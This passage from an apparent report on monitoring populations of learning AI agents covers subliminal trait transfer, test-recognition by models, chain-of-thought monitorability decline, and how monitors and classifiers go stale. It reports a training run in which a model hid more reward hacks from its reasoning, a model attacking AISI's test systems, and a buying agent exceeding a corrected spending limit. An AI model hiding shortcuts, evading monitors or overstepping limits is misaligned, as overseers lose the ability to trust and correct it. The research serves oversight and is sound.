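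δ = ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's change is

Δ · δ = η|J(x)Δ|²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's change or at right angles to it, but never away from it. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer J(x)Δ, and the proof fails.

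Cloud and colleagues found that little transferred between models through numbers unless the models shared a base. Later experiments mostly support this. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base from about 27% to as much as 59.8%, while a student with a different base did not improve.

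In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that a shared base is not strictly necessary for subliminal learning. They trained many students on number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal. The table gives the number of students that ended up keener on the animal than every control student, and the median rise in those students' probability of naming it.

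| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The rule is weaker still when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, preferences passed between most pairs of different models, and sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from the animal words themselves, to which the teacher gave higher probabilities even when the text didn't contain them. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a student's weights, so it does not depend on low-rank adapters.

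This channel should work best among a thousand forks of one model. If the forks train on one another's reports, a trait that one fork picked up could spread to the others through text that any reviewer would approve. But the detailed experiments used small models, trained them heavily on one teacher's output, and tested preferences for animals. A fork that trains on a few reports from each of many others would get a much weaker signal, and the others' traits might cancel out.

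### Model collapse

Training on machine-made text can also cause models to lose information. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on text the previous one had generated. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. They named this decline model collapse.

Sampling alone can erase rare knowledge when models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose one sentence in a thousand concerns some rare disease, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences written by the generation before. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model learns nothing about the disease and can't pass it on, so the loss is permanent.

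The loss is permanent only if each generation's text replaces everything earlier. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text normally accumulates alongside the old. In their analysis of a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error after n generations n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times the first generation's. In experiments with language models, keeping the old text also avoided the collapse.

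Developers keep their old data, so a general collapse is unlikely. A milder loss of variety is more plausible. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite an estimate that AI now writes, or helps to write, about a third of new text on the web. When rival companies train their models on this text, the models learn partly from one another.

### Errors in teams of agents

A team of agents can multiply errors even if none of them learns. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with a central coordinator by a factor of 4.4.

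The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate how much extra work coordination failures created, based on records of the agents' work. They don't measure how often the teams failed. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. If a single agent failed 40% of its tasks, a team would fail 44 to 52%.

The average also combines very different results across tasks. On financial research, where agents could divide up the sources, a coordinated team failed 36.9% of the task, against 65.1% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, independent agents failed 83%, against 43% for a single agent.

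The independent agents never exchanged messages, so they couldn't pass errors to each other. A final program joined their results without comparing them, and their errors reached the output unchecked. The experiment is good evidence for putting a check between agents and the final result, but it provides little evidence about how faults spread through a population of agents.

### The price of diversity

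Model diversity slows contagion as well as limiting common causes. In the earlier example, R was 1.5. If two-thirds of the agents that a faulty agent meets run on models that can't pick up the fault, R falls to 0.5, which is as good as detecting every case within a day. The benefit depends on how the fault spreads. A different base model will mostly stop a trait that spreads through lists of numbers, but it won't stop a false claim written in plain English.

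A drawback of a varied population is that it includes worse members. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, where Claude and Gemini made very different errors, Claude's average error score was 47.0% and Gemini's was 49.4%, but the third-best model, Llama, scored 77.6%. A company that split its work equally among the three would have an average error score of 58.0%, so it would get more variety but larger errors.

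Two other studies support the same conclusion. In the hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those recent models had errors that were more alike than those of a random selection, but they were also better models. Chen found that, where answers can be checked, combining models rarely beats using the best single one, and that any gain comes from including models that fail on different questions rather than from adding more models.

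Two or three good systems with different weaknesses are worth more than a large assortment. Paying for a second system makes the most sense where a simultaneous failure would be disastrous, as in power supply or payments, and the least where a failure is easy to reverse. Identical systems are reasonable for the many jobs in between, provided someone can test and repair them quickly.

### Whether separate learners stay different

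Drexler's specialists and Patel's increasingly varied AI minds would both provide some of this protection without anyone planning it. Whether they would provide enough depends on where shared errors come from. The measurements suggest that the weights copies inherit are not the main source, so choosing different base models would not solve most of the problem. For the 15 small models, errors were not noticeably more alike within a family than between families. On a broad mix of questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. By the variance formula, even an unlimited number of models would then be equivalent to 1/0.53 = 1.9 independent ones if they came from the same family, and 1/0.46 = 2.2 if they came from different families.

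Shared data, similar training methods and questions that are hard for everyone presumably account for much of the rest. Systems that learn on the job share less data, since a hospital's records and a shipyard's have little in common. Their skills could therefore become very different, but they could still keep the weaknesses they share. There is no particular reason a year of work on ships would remove a blind spot about medicines, or a vulnerability to a certain kind of trick, that a model had when it left the developer.

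The risk of shared failure applies most strongly to the products of 2026, which learn through notes while their weights stay fixed. Customers' agents may have different memories, but an attack on the underlying model can still work on all of them. Training the weights separately should reduce the risk more than keeping separate notes does, as Bommasani and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest. None of these studies followed forks that had learned separately at work for months, so the size of the effect is unknown.

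Other forces make the systems more alike. Owners replace old forks with copies of the newest general model, developers pool what customers' systems learn, and agents in different firms read the same web pages and share the same libraries of skills. Companies will want all of this because it also spreads good lessons. Forks could differ enough in their private experience that testing one is a poor guide to another, while still having enough in common for one flaw to affect them all.

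## Monitoring a changing population of systems

Forks of an AI system can each drift in a different direction and still share a flaw, so overseers have to look for both individual and shared faults. The argument for worry relies on the assumption that this work grows faster than people's capacity to do it. Whether it does depends on the method, because some methods need separate work for every system, while others take about as much work for a thousand systems as for ten.

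All the methods rely on what the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models before their release, calls "monitorability". Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and any other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

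### Repeated tests on a fixed set of requests

The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of requests, run it on a system after every update, and count the answers that differ from the tested version's. This estimates the drift D(0, t). Because every fork gets the same requests, an overseer can also rank a thousand forks by how far each has moved. Broad changes are easy to detect this way. If learning has changed 2% of a fork's decisions, about ten of 500 requests will get different answers, and the chance that none will is below 0.01%. But if a fault appears once in 10,000 requests, 500 requests have only about a 5% chance of triggering it.

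The test measures performance only on the requests in the set, which become outdated as the work changes. Requests written in January for a hospital's scheduling agent won't mention a clinic that opened in June. Evaluators can replace a fifth of the requests each month and use the rest to compare results with the previous month's.

A system may also recognise the test. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, in 96% of runs of one test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That doesn't mean it behaved differently as a result. But it had only the clues within a session, whereas a system with a lasting memory could come to recognise the same 500 questions if it saw them every night. Testing a copy with its learning switched off, as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, prevents the system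 from remembering the questions.

### How many runs a rare fault needs

Suppose a system fails at random in a share p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so to catch the fault with a probability of 95% an evaluator needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, n is 29,956, or about 30,000. If the evaluator recognises only half the failures, n doubles to about 60,000.

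An evaluator does the 30,000 test runs for a frozen model only once. Retesting a thousand forks that update every day takes 30 million runs a day, or about 11 billion a year. At one cent a run, testing the frozen model costs $300 in total, while testing the forks costs $300,000 a day. Tests in which an agent works for an hour with real tools cost far more than a cent per run.

Testing interactions between systems would add to the total. A thousand systems form 499,500 pairs, and 30,000 daily runs for each pair would come to about 15 billion. They also form about 166 million groups of three. Tests of pairs and groups of three could still miss patterns such as the shared naming conventions that researchers observed in groups of 24 or more.

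### Sampling when systems are alike

Those totals are what it takes to show that every fork, every day, fails less than once in 10,000 runs. An overseer may not need to show that much, because forks of one model stay alike in many ways and most pairs of systems never interact.

Suppose the overseer does only 30,000 runs a day across the whole population, or 30 on each fork. If fork i fails each run with probability pᵢ, the expected number of failures is 30 × Σpᵢ, and the chance of seeing at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−30Σpᵢ). The table gives this chance for several faults.

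| Fault | Expected failures in 30,000 runs | Chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 forks fail once in 10,000 runs | 3 | 95% |
| 100 forks fail once in 1,000 runs | 3 | 95% |
| One fork fails once in 10 runs | 3 | 96% |
| One fork fails once in 100 runs | 0.3 | 26% |
| One fork fails once in 10,000 runs | 0.003 | 0.3% |

If the forks all do the same amount of work, the chance of finding a fault depends on how many failures it causes across the population. A fault that every fork inherited takes no more sampling to find than it would in one frozen model. Sampling also finds a single fork that fails very often. It will nearly always miss a rare fault in one fork. Such a fault makes little difference to a regulator's totals but may matter a lot to that fork's users.

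Repeating a sample of 30 runs each day helps catch a fault if the fault persists. A fork that fails once in 100 runs has a 95% chance of failing at least once in ten days of sampling. A fork that fails once in 10,000 runs would take about 1,000 days to reach the same chance. It would have updated a thousand times by then, so the fault may not last long enough to be caught.

An overseer can also concentrate on the riskiest systems. If it gives the full 30,000 runs a day to each of the 20 forks that move money or control equipment, and spreads another 30,000 across the whole population, the total is 630,000 runs a day, about 2% of the original 30 million. It can then compare each fork with its tested version to find others that need closer checking.

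The same approach reduces the number of pairs to test. If each of 1,000 systems deals with ten others, there are 5,000 pairs to test instead of 499,500. If the systems do 20 kinds of job, there are only 210 combinations of kinds, counting pairs of the same kind. But the overseer has to know which systems affect one another, and a record of messages won't show, for example, that two pricing programs respond to each other's prices.

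A separate guarantee for each fork takes 30 million runs a day, and an overseer who doesn't need that guarantee can use far fewer. How much protection this gives up depends on where the faults come from. Most learning products of 2026 run many memories on one frozen model, so a pooled test finds much of what could go wrong with the model. But it would probably miss a bad rule that a service agent learned from one well-rated refund.

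### Comparing a model's internals before and after an update

An overseer with access to a model's weights can look for changes inside the model. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which takes the list of numbers h that the model produces at one point in its calculation and computes a score w · h. The developer chooses the probe's weights w from labelled examples so that the score is high when, for example, the model is processing a request that it represents internally as harmful. The probe takes very little computation, even when it runs on every request that a thousand forks receive.

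A different technique subtracts the original model's internal activity from the updated model's while both process the same text. When someone has fine-tuned a model on one narrow subject, the difference often reveals that subject, even if the text comes from random, unrelated web pages. An AI agent with access to these differences can work out what the fine-tuning was for. This is useful when an overseer doesn't know what a fork has been learning. But a fork that has spent a year on mixed work has probably changed in many small ways, which would be harder to interpret than one large change.

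Learning can also make a probe less accurate. If an update turns the direction that represents "harmful request" by an angle θ, the feature's contribution to the score is multiplied by cos θ. A turn of 60 degrees halves it, and the probe misses cases it used to catch, without producing an error message. Retraining the probe takes new labelled examples for each fork in which the direction has moved. Taylor, an AISI researcher, says that one of the most useful projects for safety researchers is to measure this movement and whether it makes new probes harder to train. Some companies have begun to use simple probes in products, but more ambitious ways of reading a model's internals are still experimental.

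### Reading memories

Inspecting agents' memories takes little labour. A thousand agents that each write 500 words of notes a day produce 500,000 words. One person reading 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, so four or five people could read everything. Deciding whether an entry is a problem takes longer than reading it, but a program can compare each agent's memory with the previous day's version and show only what changed.

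Overseers can also use text to compare agents. If the same odd rule about refunds appears in forty separate text stores within a week, it probably spread from one to another or came from a shared source. An overseer could find the repeated rule with an ordinary text search, before looking at any agent's behaviour.

A reader can't predict how a hundred sensible notes will combine, as the experiments on harmless experience showed. Reading also works only if the notes are in words, and Taylor points out that future systems may store memories as lists of numbers or keep updating their weights between sessions.

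### Reading the reasoning that models write

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe this as a unique opportunity for safety, because a monitor can look for signs that an agent intends to misbehave. They warn that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed, and that the opportunity may be fragile.

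A model's written working is most informative when the model couldn't do the task without it. Someone who needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers has to write down the intermediate results, so anyone watching can follow the calculation. Someone who can do it mentally might still write out the steps, but could leave some out. For this reason, AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models AISI had tested could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

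Practice alone might let a system that learns by updating its weights skip written reasoning steps. An agent that has planned ten thousand delivery routes may need to write less about the next one. This is a guess, but an overseer could check it by measuring whether an agent's written reasoning gets shorter over months of similar work.

### AISI's two studies in 2026

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) examines how all these kinds of evidence might weaken. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, as well as a literature review and AISI's own analysis. It covers five sources of information: how models behave, what they write in their reasoning, their internal activity, the design of their memory, and training that makes them more honest. For each source, the study examines which properties of current systems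 make it useful, how those properties might disappear, and what developers could do to keep them.

Taylor and colleagues found more than twenty ways that oversight could weaken. Models may recognise tests and behave differently in them, which already threatens some audits. New designs could let models reason in unreadable internal states instead of in text, and memory could also move into unreadable formats. Methods for reading a model's internals might make up for some of this, but they aren't mature enough yet. The study concludes that the conditions oversight depends on will probably deteriorate unless developers intervene.

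This is mainly a forecast from expert judgement. In the study, "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance that a pathway becomes as severe as stated before AI fully automates AI research. The experts disagreed about some of the most important points, including whether unreadable reasoning will replace reasoning in text and whether watching an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which accompanied the study, says existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. It also warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties they rely on, so some of the decline could go unnoticed.

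One such property is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when told to. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this than any current model, but nobody knew that at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

AISI has since measured several of these properties in new models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on 2 December that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The jump from six minutes to 40 is one example. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at following instructions to leave things out of their reasoning, although they still struggled over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use, when nobody asks them to.

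Developers have reported similar results for their own models. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines possible causes. Models that predict text better or have certain design changes can solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects reasoning to become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent.

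AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

All these results compare one frozen model with another, so they would be a problem even for an overseer of a single system. They matter more for a large population because reading text automatically is one of the few methods practical enough to use on every system every day.

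### Training that hid shortcuts

Training can also change what a monitor sees without improving the underlying behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, gives an example from a small training run, not part of any product, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts to a high score (reward hacks) and how often it mentioned them.

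During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, judging by signs in its solutions, 126 at the end. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have reported a 10% improvement. These counts are rough because the signs are an indirect measure of how many shortcuts the model took.

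Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the most likely cause, although this conclusion rests on two runs.

Anthropic has accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the reward function, the program that scores a model during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical fault that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought. The fault affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier fault had exposed a much smaller number during Opus 4.6's training. Such exposure removes a reason for trusting the models' reasoning, though it doesn't by itself show that the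 reasoning became less honest.

Systems that learn on the job create many more opportunities for the mistake of training on the evidence used to monitor them. If users can see an agent's reasoning and rate it poorly when they dislike something in it, the agent may learn to stop writing what they dislike. A company that retrains its own fork may not know that it should keep the reasoning out of the score. Taylor recommends that developers exclude the most informative and fragile sources of evidence from training entirely, so that at least one remains independent.

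### Activity logs and agent identifiers

An overseer can also watch what agents do. A log of an agent's actions, such as the tools it used, the files it changed and the messages it sent, doesn't depend on what the agent wrote in its reasoning. Logs work well for catching actions that are plainly wrong. During one of UK AISI's tests of hacking skills, which was accidentally impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. UK AISI reports that this set off an ordinary security alert and did no damage.

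Logs are less helpful when each step looks normal. An order for 1,000 pallets may be a mistake or a good deal, and the log doesn't record why the agent placed it. Logs also don't show what an agent failed to do. If a hospital's scheduling agent stops booking follow-up appointments, the only sign in the log is a lower daily count of bookings.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses logs, real-time monitoring and agent identifiers. An identifier marks an action or message as coming from an AI agent, and can include details such as which model the agent runs on and who is responsible for it. Each measure can be more or less intrusive. For example, a log might record only that an agent made a payment, or include the whole conversation that led to it. The paper considers the risks to privacy and the power that such records would give to whoever holds them.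 It also covers agents that people run on their own machines, where no central provider keeps a log. Companies that supply computing power or online services to these agents could require identifiers or logs for access.

If each agent on Moltbook had carried even a basic identifier linked to its owner, anyone could have seen on the first day how few people owned the agents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan, Wei and colleagues, argues that such measures need shared technical systems outside the agents themselves, much as the web relies on common protocols for secure connections. Among other things, this infrastructure would link actions to particular agents and users, and certify facts about an agent, such as how it behaves or what it can do.

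Certification is harder for a system that learns, because a certificate describes only the tested version, and a thousand forks updated daily produce 365,000 versions a year. An agent's identifier would have to include the version that is acting, the date of that fork's last test, and how much the fork has changed since. Otherwise, a company that checked a supplier's agent in March could be dealing with a substantially different one in September under the same name.

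How much of this an overseer can collect depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. When one organisation governs every agent, it can collect all the logs. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, they can agree on what to record. On the open internet, no central authority has all the logs, and a company's log of a negotiation includes its own agent's reasoning but not the other side's. They list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. They also warn that agents' messages to each other could drift into forms that people can't read, which would make even a complete log less useful.

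### Measures of the whole population

Some group effects are easier to find in totals than in any agent's records. Suppose 1,000 scheduling agents each handle one borderline referral a day and refuse it with a probability of 5%. If their decisions are independent, the daily number of refusals averages 50, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

If the decisions of every pair of agents have a correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the daily number of refusals increases by a factor of √(1 + 999ρ). With ρ as small as 0.01, it rises to about 23, and the daily total falls below 30 or exceeds 70 about one day in three instead of about once a year. An overseer could detect this correlation from a few weeks of daily totals, whereas comparing two agents directly would take about 40,000 cases that both had judged.

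The total might jump because, for example, the agents all picked up the same rule or a holiday brought them all unusual cases. An overseer can use the total to decide when to investigate, but needs other records to find the cause.

A regulator can monitor prices in a similar way, by tracking the gap between prices and costs, how quickly sellers match one another's changes, and what happens after one seller cuts its price. If its rivals cut too and everyone returns to the old price within days, that resembles the punishment that Calvano and colleagues' programs learned. Human sellers can do the same, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that software is responsible. The regulator also needs an outside standard, such as costs, to notice prices that have been high from the start.

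An overseer can detect a risk of shared failures before any occur by tracking how similar the systems' outputs are. One way is to give the same open-ended requests to a sample of forks every month and measure how alike the answers are. The scores would need a baseline, as with the "artificial hivemind". A steady rise over a year would suggest that the forks were losing the variety that limits common-cause failures. Neither this test nor the refusal count needs access to the systems' weights or reasoning, but both need someone who can gather results from many owners. A platform or an exchange may already have these results, but a single customer doesn't.

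### Human attention and AI monitors

All these methods produce more material than people can read. If a transcript takes five minutes to review, one person can check 96 in an eight-hour day. Checking the 30,000 test runs for a single frozen model would take one reviewer about 312 working days, which a company could manage. Checking 30 million transcripts a day would take more than 300,000 people.

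Overseers use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. The monitor reads everything, and people look only at what it flags.

The number of false alarms determines how many people are needed to review alarms. Suppose a thousand agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of those. If it also flags 1% of harmless actions, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take 105 people, who would soon expect every alarm to be false. If the monitor flags only 0.1% of harmless actions, 11 people could review the alarms, and about one in 12 would be real. Reducing false alarms can therefore do more for human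 oversight than catching a few more harmful actions.

An overseer can't determine a monitor's rates of false alarms and missed cases from the monitor alone. When AISI used an AI monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, it revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how much it missed. AISI still treats the counts as minimums.

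A second monitor helps less if it has the same weaknesses as the first. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). A monitor built on the same model as the agents it watches may also fail to recognise their mistakes. Taylor wants more research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together, or to weaken at the same time for the same reason.

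### Monitors that go out of date

A monitor learns what misconduct looks like from examples, and those examples become outdated. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) examines this problem in safety classifiers, which are models that label each request-response pair safe or unsafe so that an application can block the unsafe ones. A classifier's accuracy falls when users start asking for different things.

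Tracking how much the classifier blocks can miss a new kind of harmful request. If these requests get past the classifier, they count as safe traffic and the number of blocked items stays the same.

Sandoval and Topcu instead attach small probes to the classifier's internals to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong under the written policy of the company using the classifier. One probe checks "safe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by letting harm through, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by blocking something harmless. If a verdict is probably wrong, the method reverses it. Across three classifiers and two collections of test data, this caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier alone had let through. The number of harmless items blocked rose in some cases and fell in others.

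The same estimates show when the classifier is going out of date. The method keeps a running total for each kind of verdict,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is 1 if the probe has little confidence in verdict t and 0 otherwise, and k is slightly above the usual share of such verdicts. As an example, suppose the usual share is 2%, k is 0.03, and the alarm goes off when S reaches 10. In normal traffic, S keeps falling back to zero. If the share of doubtful verdicts rises to 5%, S grows by an average of 0.02 per verdict and reaches 10 after about 500. Nobody has to label any of the traffic for this to work.

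To test it, the researchers gradually added a category of harm that the probes had never seen to a stream of requests guarded by the classifier Llama Guard 3. They did this ten times for each of ten categories, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. After each alarm, people or a stronger model would label some recent cases and use them to retrain the probes. Within a limited labelling budget, this restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 episodes. In the rest, the classifier itself needed further training.

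The results suggest that an owner with access to an ageing monitor's internals can often repair it with few resources. They also show that a good deal of harmful traffic can arrive before anyone knows the monitor needs repair. GPT-5 Nano decided which verdicts counted as correct in the experiment. It agreed well, though not perfectly, with human labels, so the repaired monitor also reproduces some of that model's errors.

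Sandoval and Topcu simulated the change by altering the mix of requests and responses. They did not study systems that learn while a classifier monitors them. In such systems, the change would come from the responses and could differ from fork to fork. If a thousand equally busy forks share one monitor, a fork whose behaviour has changed completely accounts for only 0.1% of the traffic, far below the 11.5% at which the alarm typically went off. A separate running total for each fork would make the change stand out. But each fork provides only a thousandth of the traffic, so after a smaller change it could take weeks to collect the 500 verdicts in the example, and a fork that updates daily would change many times in those weeks.

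## Who is responsible and who can act

Monitoring helps only if someone can act on the results. After a failure, someone has to work out which systems and people caused it (attribution), stop the systems involved, and undo the damage, including whatever the systems learned. The same people can usually do all of this when a company runs one frozen model, but when agents with different owners learn from one another, these abilities can be held by different organisations or by nobody.

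### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept its rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a platform. In open environments, nobody governs the whole, and agents share only the standards their owners have chosen to adopt.

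Federated governance has been compared to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a framework from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

A company can leave the singular tier without noticing, as soon as a customer sends an agent to a service built for people.

### One faulty purchase at each tier

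Reid and colleagues give the example of a company whose buying agent spends several days negotiating for server hardware. Partway through, a manager notices that the agent's $20,000 spending limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

Suppose the price was $18,000 and learning by both agents caused the fault. The buying agent has saved a note that rechecking its limit loses deals when an offer is about to expire. The selling agent, whose weights update, has learned that buyers accept offers that expire within a minute. The buyer would have rechecked its limit if the deadline had not been so short, and would have refused the offer if it had not saved the note. The table shows who could respond if both companies belonged to one corporate group, if they traded on a marketplace with shared rules, and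 if their agents met on the open internet.

| | One group | Marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the fault | The group | Both companies, if they share records | Perhaps nobody |
| Stop the agents | The group | The marketplace can suspend both | Each owner can stop its own |
| Reverse the purchase | The group | The marketplace, for a limited time | The seller, if willing, or a court |
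| Remove the lessons | The group | Each owner, from its own agent | Each owner, from its own agent |

The group has both agents' logs, but they may not be enough to find a culprit. According to Reid and colleagues, attribution can fail because the record is incomplete, the decisive step is hard to pick out, or there was no decisive step and the harm came from many reasonable actions together. Better records help in the first two cases, but not with this purchase, which investigators can attribute only to the two agents jointly. The group should therefore decide in advance which manager answers for each agent and process. It should also give every agent its own identity, since a shared account's log may not show whose instructions an agent was following.

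The group can easily stop the agents unless the agents have started sub-agents, which can keep running after the agent that launched them shuts down. A shutdown command therefore has to pass down the whole chain.

On the marketplace, the buyer's log contains nothing about how the seller's agent came to favour short deadlines. Reid and colleagues propose a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the company to its account of events but does not prove that the account is true.

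If the marketplace has a cooling-off period, the buyer can cancel before the seller ships the servers. After that, the buyer has to go through a dispute process that moves only as fast as people can handle it, and the seller may already have allocated stock and hired subcontractors. The marketplace can order a refund, but it can't directly change what either agent has learned. It could refuse to readmit an agent until the owner shows that the fault is fixed. Otherwise, the seller has little reason to remove a habit that wins sales.

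On the open internet, the buyer may not know who owns the selling agent. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but nobody does this for agents that people host themselves. An agent that cheats one customer can approach the next under another name. The company that rents out the computers the agent runs on could switch it off, if anyone can find that company. Payment networks can help a little. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, shows the merchant and the banks on both sides that an agent made the payment.

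Baronchelli judges any such arrangement by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The buyer can do this in a group or a marketplace, but may not be able to on the open internet, even though every agent involved has an owner.

The example is still hypothetical, but agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits. The suppliers still use human negotiators.

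### Removing what an agent has learned

After a refund, both agents still have the lessons that led to the purchase. The buyer's lesson is a note, so a supervisor can delete it. But the agent may have used that note to write others, and an overnight tidying of its memory may have merged it into a general rule that speed matters most. The agent could also relearn the lesson from its records of past deals, which still suggest that hurrying works. To find everything that came from the note, the company must have tagged each entry with its origin and carried the tag into anything derived from it. Security engineers already use this technique, called taint tracing, to track data through software.

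The seller's lesson has no entry to delete, and restoring an older copy of the weights loses the later learning too. It is tempting to subtract the one bad update instead, but a model with a single weight w shows why that fails. Suppose each training example has a target y and changes the weight by the rule

w ← w + 0.1(y − w)

The weight starts at its correct value, 0, and one bad example with a target of 10 moves it to 1. Ten good examples with a target of 0 follow, and each reduces the weight by 10%, leaving it at 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. If the owner now subtracts the bad update of 1, the weight becomes −0.65, which is further from 0 than 0.35 was. The correct amount to subtract is 0.35, which depends on everything the model learned after the bad example.

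In a model with billions of weights, the exact remedy is to go back to the last good copy and repeat all the later training without the bad example. To do this, the owner must have kept that copy and every later example, in order. For a fork that updates daily, removing a lesson from 90 days ago means repeating 90 days of updates. Even then, the agent may relearn the habit, because the later examples come from deals in which it was already hurrying its customers.

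Owners could make a learned fault easier to remove by putting each month's learning in a separate low-rank adapter. They could then take out the adapter that contains the fault, although the adapters trained after it would have adjusted to its presence.

By the time anyone finds a bad lesson, other systems may have learned it too. The buyer's agent may have saved its note to a library that other companies' agents consult, and the seller's supplier may have built the habit into an update for all its customers. The library's operator can withdraw an entry, as operators of software registries already do with compromised packages, but this doesn't fix agents that have already copied the note or trained on it. Reid and colleagues report that there is no way to coordinate such a withdrawal across several registries, and no forum where their operators could agree on one.

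They describe a similar problem with agents' credentials. Once a credential is in circulation, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it that it is no longer valid, so designers make credentials expire quickly. Shared lessons could carry expiry dates for the same reason. Systems would then have to recheck each expired lesson before continuing to use it, including many that were still good.

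### The Medicare breach

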